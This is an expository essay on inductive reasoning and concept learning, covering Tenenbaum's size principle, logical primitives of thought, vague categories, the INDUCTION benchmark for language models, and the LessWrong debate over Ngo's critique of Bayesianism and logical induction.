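If the examples are random picks from a concept with h members, each has probability 1/h, and n of them have probability 1/h<sup>n</sup>. The examples therefore favour smaller concepts that fit them over larger ones, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle. Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers and six powers of two, counting from 2. One example, 16, favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. Four examples that fit both concepts favour it by (50/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4,800, so the ratings follow a sharp rule.

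The smallest run of consecutive numbers that contains 16, 23, 19 and 20 is 16 to 23, which has 8 members. The run from 15 to 24 has 10, so the four examples favour the smaller run by a factor of only (10/8)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.4, and several other runs do almost as well. The model averages the predictions of these runs, so its own predictions fall off gradually, even though each run either includes a number or excludes it.

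This model accounts for 91% of the variation in the ratings. Without the size principle, it accounts for 74%, and a model that adopts the smallest hypothesis that fits accounts for 47%.

The size principle is sound for anyone who knows that the examples were picked at random from the concept, so a theory of ideal reasoning should agree with it. But the list of 33 properties only describes how people think. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has four members, all of them among the examples, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by a factor of (6/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 5. The model avoids this conclusion only because Tenenbaum left such concepts off the list. People seem to leave them out too, though nothing in the experiment justifies this.

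In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn played the same game with language models. The models relied more on mathematical rules than people did and needed more examples before they generalised. People and models start from different assumptions, but this doesn't make either more rational.

### Which logical words people think with

A fixed list of properties can't explain how people make new concepts by combining old ones, as in "half-sister" or "the tallest building in Cambridge". Many psychologists therefore suppose that people have a language of thought, an inner code with some basic predicates and ways of combining them. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), tried to find out which ways of combining are basic. (This is Noah Goodman, not the Nelson Goodman of "grue".)

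The method relies on the fact that a concept's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to express it. "Blue or a circle" needs one connective. "Blue or a circle, but not both" needs four in a language that has only "and", "or" and "not", but one in a language that also has "exclusive or". If people find the second concept much harder to learn, "exclusive or" is probably not a basic connective in the language they think in.

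The study had 1,596 online participants and 108 concepts. Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each time, they saw a set of one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size, and judged which were wudsy. The right answers then stayed on the screen while they went on to the next set, for up to 25 sets. Some concepts were as simple as "blue". Others depended on the rest of the set, such as "exactly one other element is the same colour".

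Participants answered correctly 78% of the time, compared with the 56% expected from guessing. The average score on a concept rose gradually, but many individuals made errors until they suddenly understood the concept and then answered almost perfectly. Perhaps nobody found the rule for the hardest concepts.

### A prior over formulas

In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) modelled people learning concepts from a few examples as Bayesians whose hypotheses are logical formulas. The model's prior comes from a grammar that builds formulas by random choices. Piantadosi and colleagues extended the model.

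A made-up grammar shows how this favours short formulas. Suppose each part of a formula has probability 1/2 of being one of nine equally likely basic features, and probability 1/6 each of being "and", "or" or "not".

- "Blue" has probability 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18.
- "Blue and a circle" has probability 1/6 × 1/18 × 1/18, or about 1 in 2,000.
- "Blue or a circle, but not both" takes at least four connectives and four features, and a formula of that length has a probability of about 1 in 136 million.

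If we add "exclusive or" to the grammar and give each of the four connectives a probability of 1/8, the probability of the last concept rises to about 1 in 2,600.

The grammar generates infinitely many formulas, and no program can go through them all, so the researchers used a standard sampling method. In its simplest form, it starts from one formula and repeatedly proposes a random change. It always accepts a change that makes the formula more probable given the examples, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. In the long run, how often it visits each formula is proportional to that formula's probability. The researchers took 100,000 such steps for each concept and each number of examples, and found that ten formulas or fewer usually held nearly all the probability.

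They then fitted the model with different sets of connectives. Each concept had two sequences of examples, one for fitting and one for testing. For concepts that need only connectives, the results on the test sequences included these:

| Model of the learner | Share of variation in answers explained |
|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% |
| "And", "or", "not" | 87% |
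| "Not both" alone | 84% |
| The first language, with no preference for short formulas | 77% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | 55% |

"Not both" can express everything the other connectives can, but often needs much longer formulas. The richest language predicted the answers significantly better than "not both" alone, but the data didn't show whether it predicted them better than "and", "or" and "not".

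Across all 108 concepts, the best language also had the quantifiers "there is", "for every" and "at most one". It explained 66% of the variation, compared with at most 59% for languages without quantifiers. Adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share", made the fit worse every time.

These results describe what adults find natural in one kind of task. People can still understand "not both" perfectly well, and an ideal reasoner has no reason to copy the human choice of connectives. The model also describes the answers of a group, and Piantadosi and colleagues warn that an individual may not reason the way the group average suggests. A person who suddenly grasps a concept may have been considering just one rule at a time.

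### Compared with Solomonoff's predictor

Like Solomonoff's mixture, the model gives long hypotheses less weight, updates the weights as evidence arrives, and predicts with a weighted average. The largest difference is that a formula about five coloured shapes always produces an answer quickly, whereas some of Solomonoff's programs never finish.

This makes the model usable, but it also limits what we can learn about logical induction from the experiment. The participants were choosing between hypotheses such as "blue or a circle", and they could easily check whether each one fit the sets on the screen, so they had almost no logical uncertainty.

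A model with a limited language also can never learn some concepts. For example, a model with connectives but no quantifiers cannot learn "there is another object of the same colour", which people learn fairly quickly. Solomonoff's mixture, by contrast, eventually learns every computable pattern.

In theory, the choice of language matters less to Solomonoff's predictor, because changing it adds at most a constant to the total loss. But a participant in the wudsy study gave only about 75 answers. Someone who gave each answer a 50% chance would lose 75 points in log loss, so a guarantee that allows an extra loss of 100 points doesn't ensure better predictions than chance. A learner with so few examples depends on already having a suitable language.

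The fitted model also has human weaknesses. It treats nearly half of the labels as noise, and it gives an example from ten steps back about a tenth of the weight of a recent one, even though the earlier answers were still on the screen. These features help predict people's behavior, but they don't belong in a theory of ideal reasoning unless the theory also accounts for the effort of looking back.

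### Everyday categories

Piantadosi and colleagues don't claim that most human concepts are logical rules. In 1975 the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis argued that members of everyday categories such as fruit and vehicles share a general resemblance, not a set of defining features.

People also find some members of a category more typical than others. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* lists fruit in order of typicality from orange, banana and pear down to date and tomato, and furniture from chair down to vase. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but definitely a bird, so an item can be atypical without its membership being in doubt. For many items, though, membership is doubtful. When the psychologist James Hampton asked people to classify things, they only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges.

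In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 students 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked them in two separate sessions whether the first belonged to the second. According to a passage quoted in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, the students changed their answers for 22% of the borderline pairs, such as "olive" and "fruit", but for under 3% of the clear ones. Carelessness would have affected both kinds, so the students were probably unsure about the borderline pairs in particular. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) calls a concept vague if its category has no clearly defined boundary.

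This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about whether a large number is prime, which a calculation will settle. Nobody knows of a calculation that would settle the question about the olive, so a theory that guarantees correct beliefs about everything the axioms prove is little help in such cases.

Other answers conflict with coherence. *Concepts and Prototypes* reports that nobody classed a mushroom as a fruit and 50% called it a vegetable, but 90% said it was either a fruit or a vegetable. If everyone had answered all three questions consistently, the last figure could not have been above 50%. Prices of 0, 50 and 90 cents for the three claims would let a trader buy the first two, sell the third and keep 40 cents whatever a mushroom is. A logical inductor could not keep making this mistake forever. Either people reason badly here, or they take "a fruit or a vegetable" to mean a separate,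 loose category, in which case the answers don't contradict each other.

People also disagree about what words mean more than they realise. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, by Marti, Wu and colleagues, used similarity ratings and feature judgments to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty different meanings across the population, so someone learning such a noun has no single correct set of things it refers to.

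### Finding a definition for a labelled set

An artificial task can avoid these problems by starting from a sharp definition. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a benchmark that does this for language models. Each problem describes several small "worlds", most with between 5 and 12 objects. Objects may have the properties P and Q, and two kinds of arrows, R and S, run between them. Some objects in each world are labelled. The model must write one first-order formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world, and a computer can check the answer.

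A second kind of problem adds worlds where the formula must disagree with at least one label, which is meant to rule out tempting shortcuts. In a third kind, some facts are missing, and the formula only has to match the labels under at least one way of filling them in.

| Kind of problem | Problems | Best language model | Best score without very long formulas | General symbolic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
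| All facts given | 375 | 50.7% (Grok 4) | 46.7% (Grok 4) | 48.8% |
| With worlds to avoid | 200 | 82.5% (GPT-5.2) | 78.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 82.0% |
| Some facts missing | 200 | 93.5% (GPT-5.4) | 64.0% (GPT-5.4) | 100% |

Stronger models have come out since, so the kinds of mistake are more interesting than the scores. A common mistake was to replace a condition on all of an object's neighbours with a condition on at least one of them. For example, when the rule was "every object that x has an R arrow to has an S arrow to something with property P", a model might answer "x has an R arrow to something with property P".

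Batzoglou also tested correct formulas on new worlds. When all facts were given, GPT-5.4's formulas matched 92.6% of the new worlds if they were at most one symbol longer than the original definition, and 24.8% if they were longer. Hard problems might have produced both long formulas and poor results, so Batzoglou compared different models' correct answers to the same problem. Compact formulas matched 86.9% of the new worlds and bloated ones 12.5%. In the problems with worlds to avoid, even compact formulas matched fewer than 17%. Many different formulas fit the evidence in those problems, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model has found the concept.

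The benchmark favours short answers by design, since its definitions come from about 200 fairly short templates. There is also a general reason to trust a short formula that fits the examples. Suppose a bad formula is one that gets at least half of all objects wrong. The chance that a particular bad formula fits 40 objects drawn at random is at most 1/2<sup>40</sup>. About a million formulas take 20 bits to write, so the chance that any bad one among them fits is at most about one in a million. There are 2<sup>60</sup> formulas that take 60 bits, and for these the same calculation gives no useful limit on the chance that a bad one fits.

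This result gives a guarantee after 40 examples, which the logical induction criterion never does. The result assumes that the examples are random and that the learner can check each formula. It holds in any language, including one with "grue" as a basic word, as long as the learner fixes the language before seeing the examples. But in an unsuitable language, the learner may find no short formula that fits the examples.

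## Whether concepts with blurred edges fit a theory of true and false sentences

Whether an olive is a fruit may have no definite answer, but logical induction, like standard probability theory, assumes that every sentence is either true or false. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that this assumption is a mistake in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The comments on the essay include several detailed objections.

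### Five claims that make up Bayesianism

Ngo divides Bayesianism, as an account of ideal reasoning, into five claims.

1. The reasoner thinks in terms of propositions, each of which is either true or false.
2. The reasoner gives each proposition a credence.
3. Credences represent subjective degrees of belief.
4. At any one time, the credences obey the axioms of probability.
5. The reasoner revises them by applying Bayes' rule to new evidence.

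He then sorts the alternatives by the first claim that their supporters reject.

| Theory | First claim rejected | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional epistemology | 2 | Knowledge as a yes-or-no matter |
| Frequentism | 3 | Probability as long-run frequency |
| Logical induction | 4 | Coherence in the limit |
| Radical probabilism | 5 | Freedom to revise credences, as long as they eventually settle |

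Logical induction also departs from the fifth claim, because an inductor's prices can change when traders finish a calculation, even without any new observation. This makes it closely related to radical probabilism.

### Revising beliefs without Bayes' rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed radical probabilism. *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2022) quotes Jeffrey's proposal to give belief the role that philosophers had assigned to knowledge.

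Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* explains how Jeffrey changed ordinary conditioning, which assumes that the reasoner becomes certain of some observation and that its credences conditional on that observation stay the same.

Jeffrey thought people were rarely certain of what they had observed. Suppose a shopper glimpses a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. If she thinks 90% of the red cloths in the shop are wool, and 30% of the others, her credence that this one is wool should be

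0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

This rule, known as Jeffrey updating, averages the results of conditioning on "red" and on "not red". If she were certain that the cloth was red, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

Jeffrey also allowed conditional credences to change. A Dutch book argument against this assumes that the bookie knows in advance how a reasoner will revise her beliefs. But someone who sees a convincing proof of a claim she thought was false may have no plan for what to believe next and have to think about it. A bookie who can't predict what she will conclude has no guaranteed profit.

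Demski uses the buy-low, sell-high argument to show that a reasoner's credence in a statement still can't swing back and forth forever. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) defends Jeffrey against the charge that credences can't be subjective if some are better than others. For Demski, objectivity is the stable opinion a reasoner eventually reaches, though two logical inductors can reach different stable opinions about a sentence that the axioms leave open.

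### Four ways to be partly true

Radical probabilism and logical induction both keep the first claim, that propositions are simply true or false. Ngo gives four reasons to doubt it:

- Words such as "large" and "happy" have no sharp boundaries.
- "The shop is 500 metres away" can be roughly true but exactly false.
- Whether a statement is true can depend on the context.
- Some sentences are nonsense. "There's a tiger in my house" is false and its negation is true, but negating "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" produces more nonsense.

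Ngo illustrates the third point with a story from *purpose of meaning*, a chapter on David Chapman's website Meaningness. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a friend says yes. The first person looks and can't find any, and the friend explains that the water is in the cells of the eggplant.

If the first person is thirsty, "yes" was the wrong answer. But in a biochemistry laboratory, it could be a useful warning to someone who wants to store a chemical that traces of moisture would spoil. It could even be the right answer for thirsty people lost in the desert, if the eggplant were their only source of water.

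Chapman doesn't think we can solve the problem by giving "water" two meanings, one for drinking and one for chemistry. If you ask a friend whether there is any water, and they say "yes" because there is some weak lemonade, that may be a helpful answer, although lemonade fits neither meaning. The friend has to work out what you want to do, and Chapman thinks there is no general method for this.

Ngo concludes that truth comes in degrees, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 1. Fuzzy logic is an existing theory of such degrees, but he doesn't adopt it. He thinks it lacks most of the attractions of ordinary logic, and that a single scale may be too simple for all four problems. He also admits he can't say what would make a statement 70% true instead of 80% true.

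### Uncertainty about meaning

In a comment on the essay, the researcher John Wentworth agreed that these problems were real but argued that degrees of truth don't help with any of them. If the shop is 503 metres away, "500 metres" is off by 3 metres, which is more useful for a walker to know than a truth value of 0.99. A truth value of 0.3 for "there is water in the refrigerator" would not help the thirsty person or the chemist.

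Wentworth would represent the speaker's meaning as a latent variable, a quantity nobody observes but that a probabilistic model includes to explain what people do observe. Suppose a listener knows that the refrigerator contains only an eggplant, and thinks it 95% likely that the asker wants a drink and 5% likely that the asker is worried about moisture. "There is water in the refrigerator" is false on the first meaning and true on the second, so the probability that it is true is 5%. If the asker is holding a jar of chemicals, this probability rises, but the statement is still either true or false on each meaning.

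Ngo replied that sometimes there is no definite meaning to discover. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. By then, people might have engineered themselves into a new species, uploaded their minds to computers, or all been frozen for later revival. If the friend had never considered these possibilities, there may be no fact about whether the prediction would be true in those cases.

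Wentworth answered that a latent variable can remain uncertain even when a reasoner knows every physical fact. His example is a simple model of a gas, in which the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knew every velocity could still only estimate the temperature. By the standard formula, the uncertainty is about 10% with 200 measured velocities and about 0.1% with two million. The model contains only the particles, so no further facts could remove the uncertainty.

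The example shows that probability theory permits uncertainty that no evidence could resolve. But it doesn't show that the friend's prediction has a hidden meaning, and calling someone uncertain is odd when there is nothing for them to be right about.

Another commenter suggested asking speakers to define their vague words. Demski replied that the words in the definitions would be somewhat vague too, and that people also think with vague concepts such as "bald", "table" and "chair", so there may be no precise idea behind the words. The commenter responded that people need to remove only the vagueness that affects their decisions. That is good practical advice, but it doesn't make the concepts more precise.

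Wentworth also proposed treating categories as clusters of similar things, with uncertainty about which cluster an object belongs to. This leaves out typicality. Someone who learns that a bird can't fly should be less confident that it nests in trees, even though it is still certainly a bird. A more detailed probabilistic model could include a separate variable for typicality, so this is an objection to simple cluster models, not to probability in general.

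### Degrees of truth and the liar paradox

Demski gave a different argument for degrees of truth, based on the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. If truth values can be any number from 0 to 1, and the value of "X is false" is 1 minus the value of X, then the sentence's value v must satisfy v = 1 − v, so v is 1/2.

Adding 1/2 as a third value would not be enough, because the sentence "This sentence is either false or half true" would cause another contradiction. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz's solution uses the whole range from 0 to 1 and requires truth values to depend continuously on one another. This rules out sentences such as "This sentence is less than completely true", whose value would have to change discontinuously. A logical inductor avoids a similar paradox about its own credences because its traders' orders have to be continuous.

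Wentworth accepted that self-reference requires something like degrees of truth, but expected the result to look basically Bayesian, as he thinks logical induction does. Demski agreed. But a paradox about the word "false" isn't evidence that "large" or "happy" has degrees of truth. To connect the paradox to vague words like these, Demski relies on the philosopher Hartry Field's further proposal that truth itself is vague.

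### How a logical inductor could treat "bald"

A logical inductor's language has no vague words, but we can add a symbol for one and use axioms to describe only its clear cases. Let B(n) stand for "a person with n hairs on their head is bald", and suppose the axioms are:

- B(0) is true.
- B(100,000) is false.
- For each n from 0 to 99,999, if B(n + 1) is true, so is B(n).

These axioms settle B(n) only for 0 and 100,000 hairs. Non-dogmatism keeps the limit credence in every other case strictly between 0 and 1, and coherence prevents it from rising as the number of hairs increases. An inductor's limit credence might be 90% for 1,000 hairs and 40% for 5,000. Another inductor might have different limit credences, which is acceptable because competent speakers also disagree about borderline cases. Both would become certain that if a person with 5,000 hairs is bald, so is a person with 1,000.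 Demski gave a similar comparison as an example of what fuzzy logic gets right about vague words.

The limit credences are therefore quite like degrees of truth. To see where they differ, suppose both fall evenly from 1 at no hairs to 0 at 100,000 hairs, and consider the sentence "if B(n) is true, so is B(n + 1)".

| Claim | Łukasiewicz's truth value | Inductor's limit credence |
|---|---|---|
| One extra hair makes no difference at a particular n | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |
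| One extra hair makes no difference at any n | 0.99999 | 0 |

In fuzzy logic, a statement about every case is usually only as true as its least true case, so the second claim is almost completely true. The inductor gives it a limit credence of 0 because, together with the axiom that someone with no hair is bald, it implies that someone with 100,000 hairs is bald. The inductor therefore gives a limit credence of 1 to the claim that there is an exact number of hairs at which people stop being bald, even though nothing determines what that number is.

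Many people would find this certainty absurd. It comes from ordinary true-or-false logic, so any reasoner who uses that logic and accepts the axioms has to accept it too. The inductor still treats individual borderline cases sensibly. A more practical problem is that a price doesn't show whether a sentence is vague or merely unproved. B(5,000) and a difficult theorem might both be priced at 40 cents, but more computing will settle only the theorem.

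Vagueness therefore doesn't show that a logical inductor must misrepresent concepts such as BALD, but it does mean we can't treat English sentences as sentences in the inductor's language. Someone has to choose the symbols and write axioms that leave the borderline cases open.

Context makes this translation much harder. Chapman's *Meaningness* points out that the same sentence can be true in one sense, false in another and meaningless in a third. The axioms for "bald" take three lines, but nobody can write axioms that settle what "water" refers to in every conversation if there is no general method for working out what people mean. Chapman also argues that probabilistic theories cannot work without definite beliefs and outcomes.

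Nonsense is easier to exclude, because a formal language can have rules about which strings of symbols count as sentences. But these rules don't exclude everything that seems meaningless in English. If we translate Chomsky's example as "everything that is a colorless green idea sleeps furiously", it is true, because there are no such ideas. When one commenter defended this result, Ngo replied that the same reasoning would make "Dragons are attacking Paris" true. The commenter answered that this sentence implies that there are dragons. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on an understanding of English that the logic can't provide.

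Several commenters thought that most of these difficulties disappear when beliefs are about expected observations. "The asker will drink what is in the jug" is much more definite than "there is water in the refrigerator", though "drink" has borderline cases too. Predicting observations may therefore be a better use for a logical inductor than deciding whether English sentences are true.

### Propositions or whole models

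In a review about a year later, Ngo wrote that he regretted starting with degrees of truth and that his main point was that people should reason in terms of models, meaning mathematical structures that describe some aspect of reality. A model of the weather might contain variables for temperature and pressure, with a procedure for updating them. A simple model of the Earth is a sphere.

Ngo gives two reasons for preferring models. The first is that many models are hard to express in sentences, including people's sense of a friend's personality and the knowledge stored in a neural network. A weight of 0.3 in such a network isn't by itself a claim about the world. Wentworth replies that a model may be expressible as propositions even if we don't know how to write it that way.

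The second reason is that we can judge a model as a whole. Ngo compares three statements:

1. The Earth is a sphere.
2. Every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre.
3. Every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre.

The first seems mostly true and the second exactly true. The third follows from them but seems ridiculous, because it implies that there are no mountains. Ngo avoids the problem by separating claims within the model from claims about the model. Within the spherical model, all distances are equal. The model as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat one. It is useful for astronomy but bad for deciding where to ski.

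In his review, Ngo used this example against Wentworth. If Wentworth represents the vagueness of "sphere" by giving the first statement a credence of 80%, he must give the third at least 80% too, although it is clearly false. Ngo concluded that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability.

This is a good objection to giving each English sentence one fixed meaning, but Wentworth's proposal lets meanings vary. If "sphere" allows deviations of 1%, the first statement is true, and so is the third if "equally far" has the same tolerance, since the distances range from about 6,353 to 6,384 kilometres. If "sphere" and "equally far" allow no deviation, both statements are false. The third seems much worse because "equally far" suggests an exact comparison, so a change of wording can change the standard of accuracy.

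Demski doubted that models could replace propositions. The programs in Solomonoff's mixture are models, but they consist of bits, and "bit 37 of the program is a 1" is a proposition. In a model made of differential equations, the equations are propositions too. Demski argued that doing without propositions entirely would require giving up mathematical treatment.

Ngo answered that propositions are suitable for describing a model, but that a claim such as "this model describes the weather well" is almost never completely true or false. He acknowledged a tension in his view. If a variable in a model corresponds to something real, people can use the model to state propositions about the world, such as "the real temperature is approximately the value of this variable". He suggested a middle position between treating every unit of thought as a precise claim and judging models only by their predictions.

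Another commenter, Kaarel, objected that Ngo had combined two meanings of "model". A logician's model is a mathematical structure that gives meanings to the symbols of a language, so that sentences in the language are true or false. For example, seven points and seven lines can form a model of the axioms of projective geometry. In everyday thinking, using a model means comparing an unfamiliar situation with one that is easier to understand. Someone might work out the distance to the North Pole from the angle of the sun by picturing the Earth as a rotating ball. Such a picture can be incomplete, and it might even contain a hidden contradiction, which a logician's model can't.

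Ngo later wrote that this criticism deserved a substantial reply and that he was unsure whether he should have used mathematical logic to explain his point. Logical induction already uses something like a logician's models, since it values a trader's shares using worlds that each make every sentence true or false. These worlds are nothing like the picture of a rotating ball, so using models in the logician's sense isn't enough to give the theory the kind of thinking Ngo wants.

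### Comparing theories that are all false

Degrees of truth seem more useful for comparing scientific theories. Newton's mechanics isn't exactly true, and neither is general relativity, which conflicts with quantum mechanics. But both are much closer to the truth than Aristotle's physics. This difference is hard to express with credences, since a reasoner can be certain that all three are false.

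A commenter described two ways to interpret a theory's probability in such cases. It could be the probability that the theory is the closest to the truth of those being considered, or its probability on the false assumption that one of them is exactly true. Ngo rejected both because a very good theory can still get a low probability. If the options are a flat Earth, a sphere and an ellipsoid, accurate measurements will give the ellipsoid nearly all the probability. The sphere will get almost none, just like the flat Earth, even though the sphere is nearly right.

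Bayesian updating can also behave badly when every hypothesis is false. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* discusses a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin. Suppose one hypothesis is that it lands heads 1/3 of the time, the other is that it lands heads 2/3 of the time, and the reasoner starts with 50% credence in each. If the first toss is heads, credence in the second hypothesis rises to 2/3, and tails on the next toss returns it to 1/2. The numbers of heads and tails in fair tosses almost certainly become equal infinitely often, so the credence never settles.

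Adding the hypothesis of a fair coin solves this case. But a coin that landed heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on would cause the same problem for a reasoner who considered only fixed biases. A logical inductor's credences always settle, even if none of the hypotheses is true, so this problem is a reason to reject claim 5 but not claim 1.

True-or-false sentences can also express how close a model is to the truth. "Every point on the Earth's solid surface is within 20 kilometres of a sphere with a radius of 6,371 kilometres" is true, and a logical inductor could assign it a credence. Mark Xu suggested measuring how true a model is by how much random error one has to add to its predictions to get the best fit. If the model treats the Earth as a sphere, that error might be small when predicting the length of a flight but large when predicting the steepness of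 a hillside. Ngo makes a similar point about machine learning, where a model's score depends heavily on the data used to test it. A model therefore probably has no single degree of truth, but we can make definite claims about its accuracy for a particular purpose.

Such claims don't explain where good models come from. Ngo notes that Bayesians measure evidence in bits, each of which rules out half the remaining possibilities. Thirty-three bits are enough to pick out one person among eight billion. He argues that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed even one usable bit about how to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, the problem would have been solved long ago. Most of the work is in constructing a theory worth testing.

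Ngo therefore sees Bayesianism as a good account of a special case, in which the reasoner already has all the relevant hypotheses and only one of them is exactly true. In 2024 he thought logical induction might offer the most promising way to define degrees of truth, based on the money each trader earns. But he noted that traders can act strategically towards one another, which makes them more like agents than like ordinary models.

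## Traders as theories, and the invention of new concepts

In 2024 Ngo objected that logical induction gives credences to propositions, when reasoners should judge how close whole models are to the truth. In 2026 he withdrew much of this criticism. A logical inductor does price propositions, but its prices come from traders that gain and lose money. Ngo now thinks traders are something like models of the world, and their wealth is something like a degree of truth. He calls logical induction a major step towards a formal theory of how scientists judge ideas.

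Ngo sees two main differences between science and Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian normally assumes that one of the hypotheses being considered is true, while scientists working on a hard problem usually don't have a true theory yet and must construct one. A Bayesian also gives a hypothesis the same credit for a fact whether the prediction came before or after the observation, while scientists fully accept a theory only once it has made successful predictions in advance.

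Traders are closer to scientific theories in both respects. In LIA, trader k places no orders before day k, so on any given day almost all traders have yet to start trading, and they earn money only from predictions that improve on current prices. A trader can also decline to trade on most questions. As a commenter on Ngo's proposal pointed out, nobody expects the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium. Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture, by contrast, has to assign a probability to every string of data. Traders also don't exclude one another. A trader that relies on the theory of evolution and one that relies on plate tectonics can both do well, whereas a Bayesian's hypotheses compete for a total probability of 1.

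Ngo also describes four gaps between logical induction and science. Traders get no credit for explaining old evidence, they don't have to contain models, they cannot build on one another, and their wealth is not the same as truth.

### Credit for facts already known

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that scientists often support a new theory with facts they have known for years. His main example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier calculated this discrepancy in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained the discrepancy. Other physicists found the argument very persuasive.

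Bayes' rule gives the argument no force. Let T be general relativity and e the discrepancy. A physicist in 1915 was already certain of e, so P(e) = 1 and P(e given T) = 1. Therefore

P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e) = P(T).

Slight doubt about e hardly helps. If P(e) is 0.99 and T implies e, a credence of 10% in T rises only to 10.1%.

One Bayesian reply is to use the credence the physicist would have had in e before learning it. This works for coin tosses, because people know what probability they gave to two heads and a tail before the tosses. But belief in Mercury's discrepancy grew over decades. Le Verrier and Simon Newcomb, who repeated the calculation around 1890, cut short an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the discrepancy might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle obtained nearly the same result by a different method in 1912. Glymour concludes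 that there is no single earlier credence to use. He adds that if scientists had to reason this way, most of them would know too little history to judge their own theories.

Garber's idea that a Bayesian can learn an implication suggests another reply. In 1915 physicists learned that T implies e, not e itself. Glymour thought this was correct in a sense but doubted that implication was exactly the right relation. If general relativity implies the discrepancy, so does general relativity combined with any irrelevant claim, and the discrepancy is no evidence for the irrelevant part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further worry that this reply needs a reasoner who is unsure of a logical fact, while the probability axioms seem to require logical omniscience.

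A logical inductor avoids this worry because it can give any credence to "T implies e" until the deductive process publishes a proof. Some traders may bet on the pattern that theories which explain a puzzling old fact usually go on to predict well. If they buy shares in T when the proof appears, the inductor's credence in T can rise. Ngo's complaint is a separate one about credit for traders. If e already costs $1, a new trader whose program contains general relativity earns nothing by buying e.

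Solomonoff induction treats old and new evidence alike. Someone who approximates it and discovers a new program can give that program the weight it would have now if it had been included from the start. This is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, times the probability it assigns to all the data so far. The penalty for length removes any advantage from memorising the data. Suppose a program treats 20 known bits as coin tosses. Writing those bits into the program raises the probability it gives them by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, but also makes it about 20 bits longer, which lowers its starting weight by about the same factor. If 5 extra bits of code are enough to generate all 20 bits, the program's weight rises by a factor of 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000.

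| | Credit for predicting a new fact | Credit for explaining a known fact | Protection against theories designed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Full | Full | Long programs start with less weight |
| Logical induction | Full, if the market had the wrong price | None | Known facts already cost about $1 |
| Scientific practice | Full | Partial | Scientists' judgement, and tests of new predictions |

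Scientists cannot copy Solomonoff's method, because nobody can measure the length of a theory that exists partly in people's heads. Physicists also need additional assumptions to get predictions from their equations, and these can hide a lot of complexity. So it is reasonable to discount explanations that come after the fact. A friend who claims only afterwards to have foreseen every movement of the stock market deserves no credit. But Einstein deserved some in 1915 for explaining the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so a rule that never gives credit for such explanations is too strict.

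Ngo suggests that the existing traders could allow for newcomers who already know the answers. Dealers in financial markets do something similar when they buy at a lower price than they sell at, in case a customer knows more than they do. But working out what a newcomer would have earned in the past seems to require rerunning the whole market, because the newcomer's orders would have changed the prices and the other traders' profits. Ngo has no detailed solution.

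### Traders without models

A trader can make money without any view of how the world works. If "A or B" costs less than A, a trader can buy "A or B", sell A and profit whatever the facts are. In Demski's example of successful prediction without understanding, a physicist turns the equations in a textbook into tables of numbers and sends the tables to the Middle Ages, with instructions for using them but no explanation of their origin. A trader that looked up its answers in the tables would earn as much as one that used the equations.

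Ngo expects that, at least in science, the largest profits will eventually go to traders whose models contain insights others lack. He would like a proof that traders with a particular betting strategy end up with almost all the wealth. One candidate is Kelly betting, in which a trader divides its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it gives them.

Suppose two Kelly bettors have $1 each and bet on whether it will rain. One gives rain a probability of 80% and the other 40%. Their bets balance when a share in "rain" costs 60 cents and a share in "no rain" costs 40 cents. The first bettor spends 80 cents on "rain" and gets one and a third shares, and the second spends 40 cents and gets two thirds of a share. If it rains, they end up with $1.33 and $0.67. A Bayesian who started with equal credences in the two bettors' hypotheses would now give them 2/3 and 1/3,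 the same proportions as the bettors' money.

Among Kelly bettors, wealth behaves like a Bayesian's credences. This makes wealth easier to interpret but less promising as a measure of truth, since Ngo wanted something that credences could not provide. The logical induction criterion, however, covers every polynomial-time trader, not only Kelly bettors.

### Building on successful traders

When scientists find a mistake in a good theory, they can correct it and keep most of their confidence in the theory. LIA has no such process. A corrected version of any trader is also a trader, so it is already on the list, but it starts with its own weight and inherits none of the original's profits. If the original is 50th on the list and the corrected version is 80th, the corrected version starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. This doesn't affect the guarantees about the infinite future,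 but it could matter a great deal to a reasoner that runs for a finite time.

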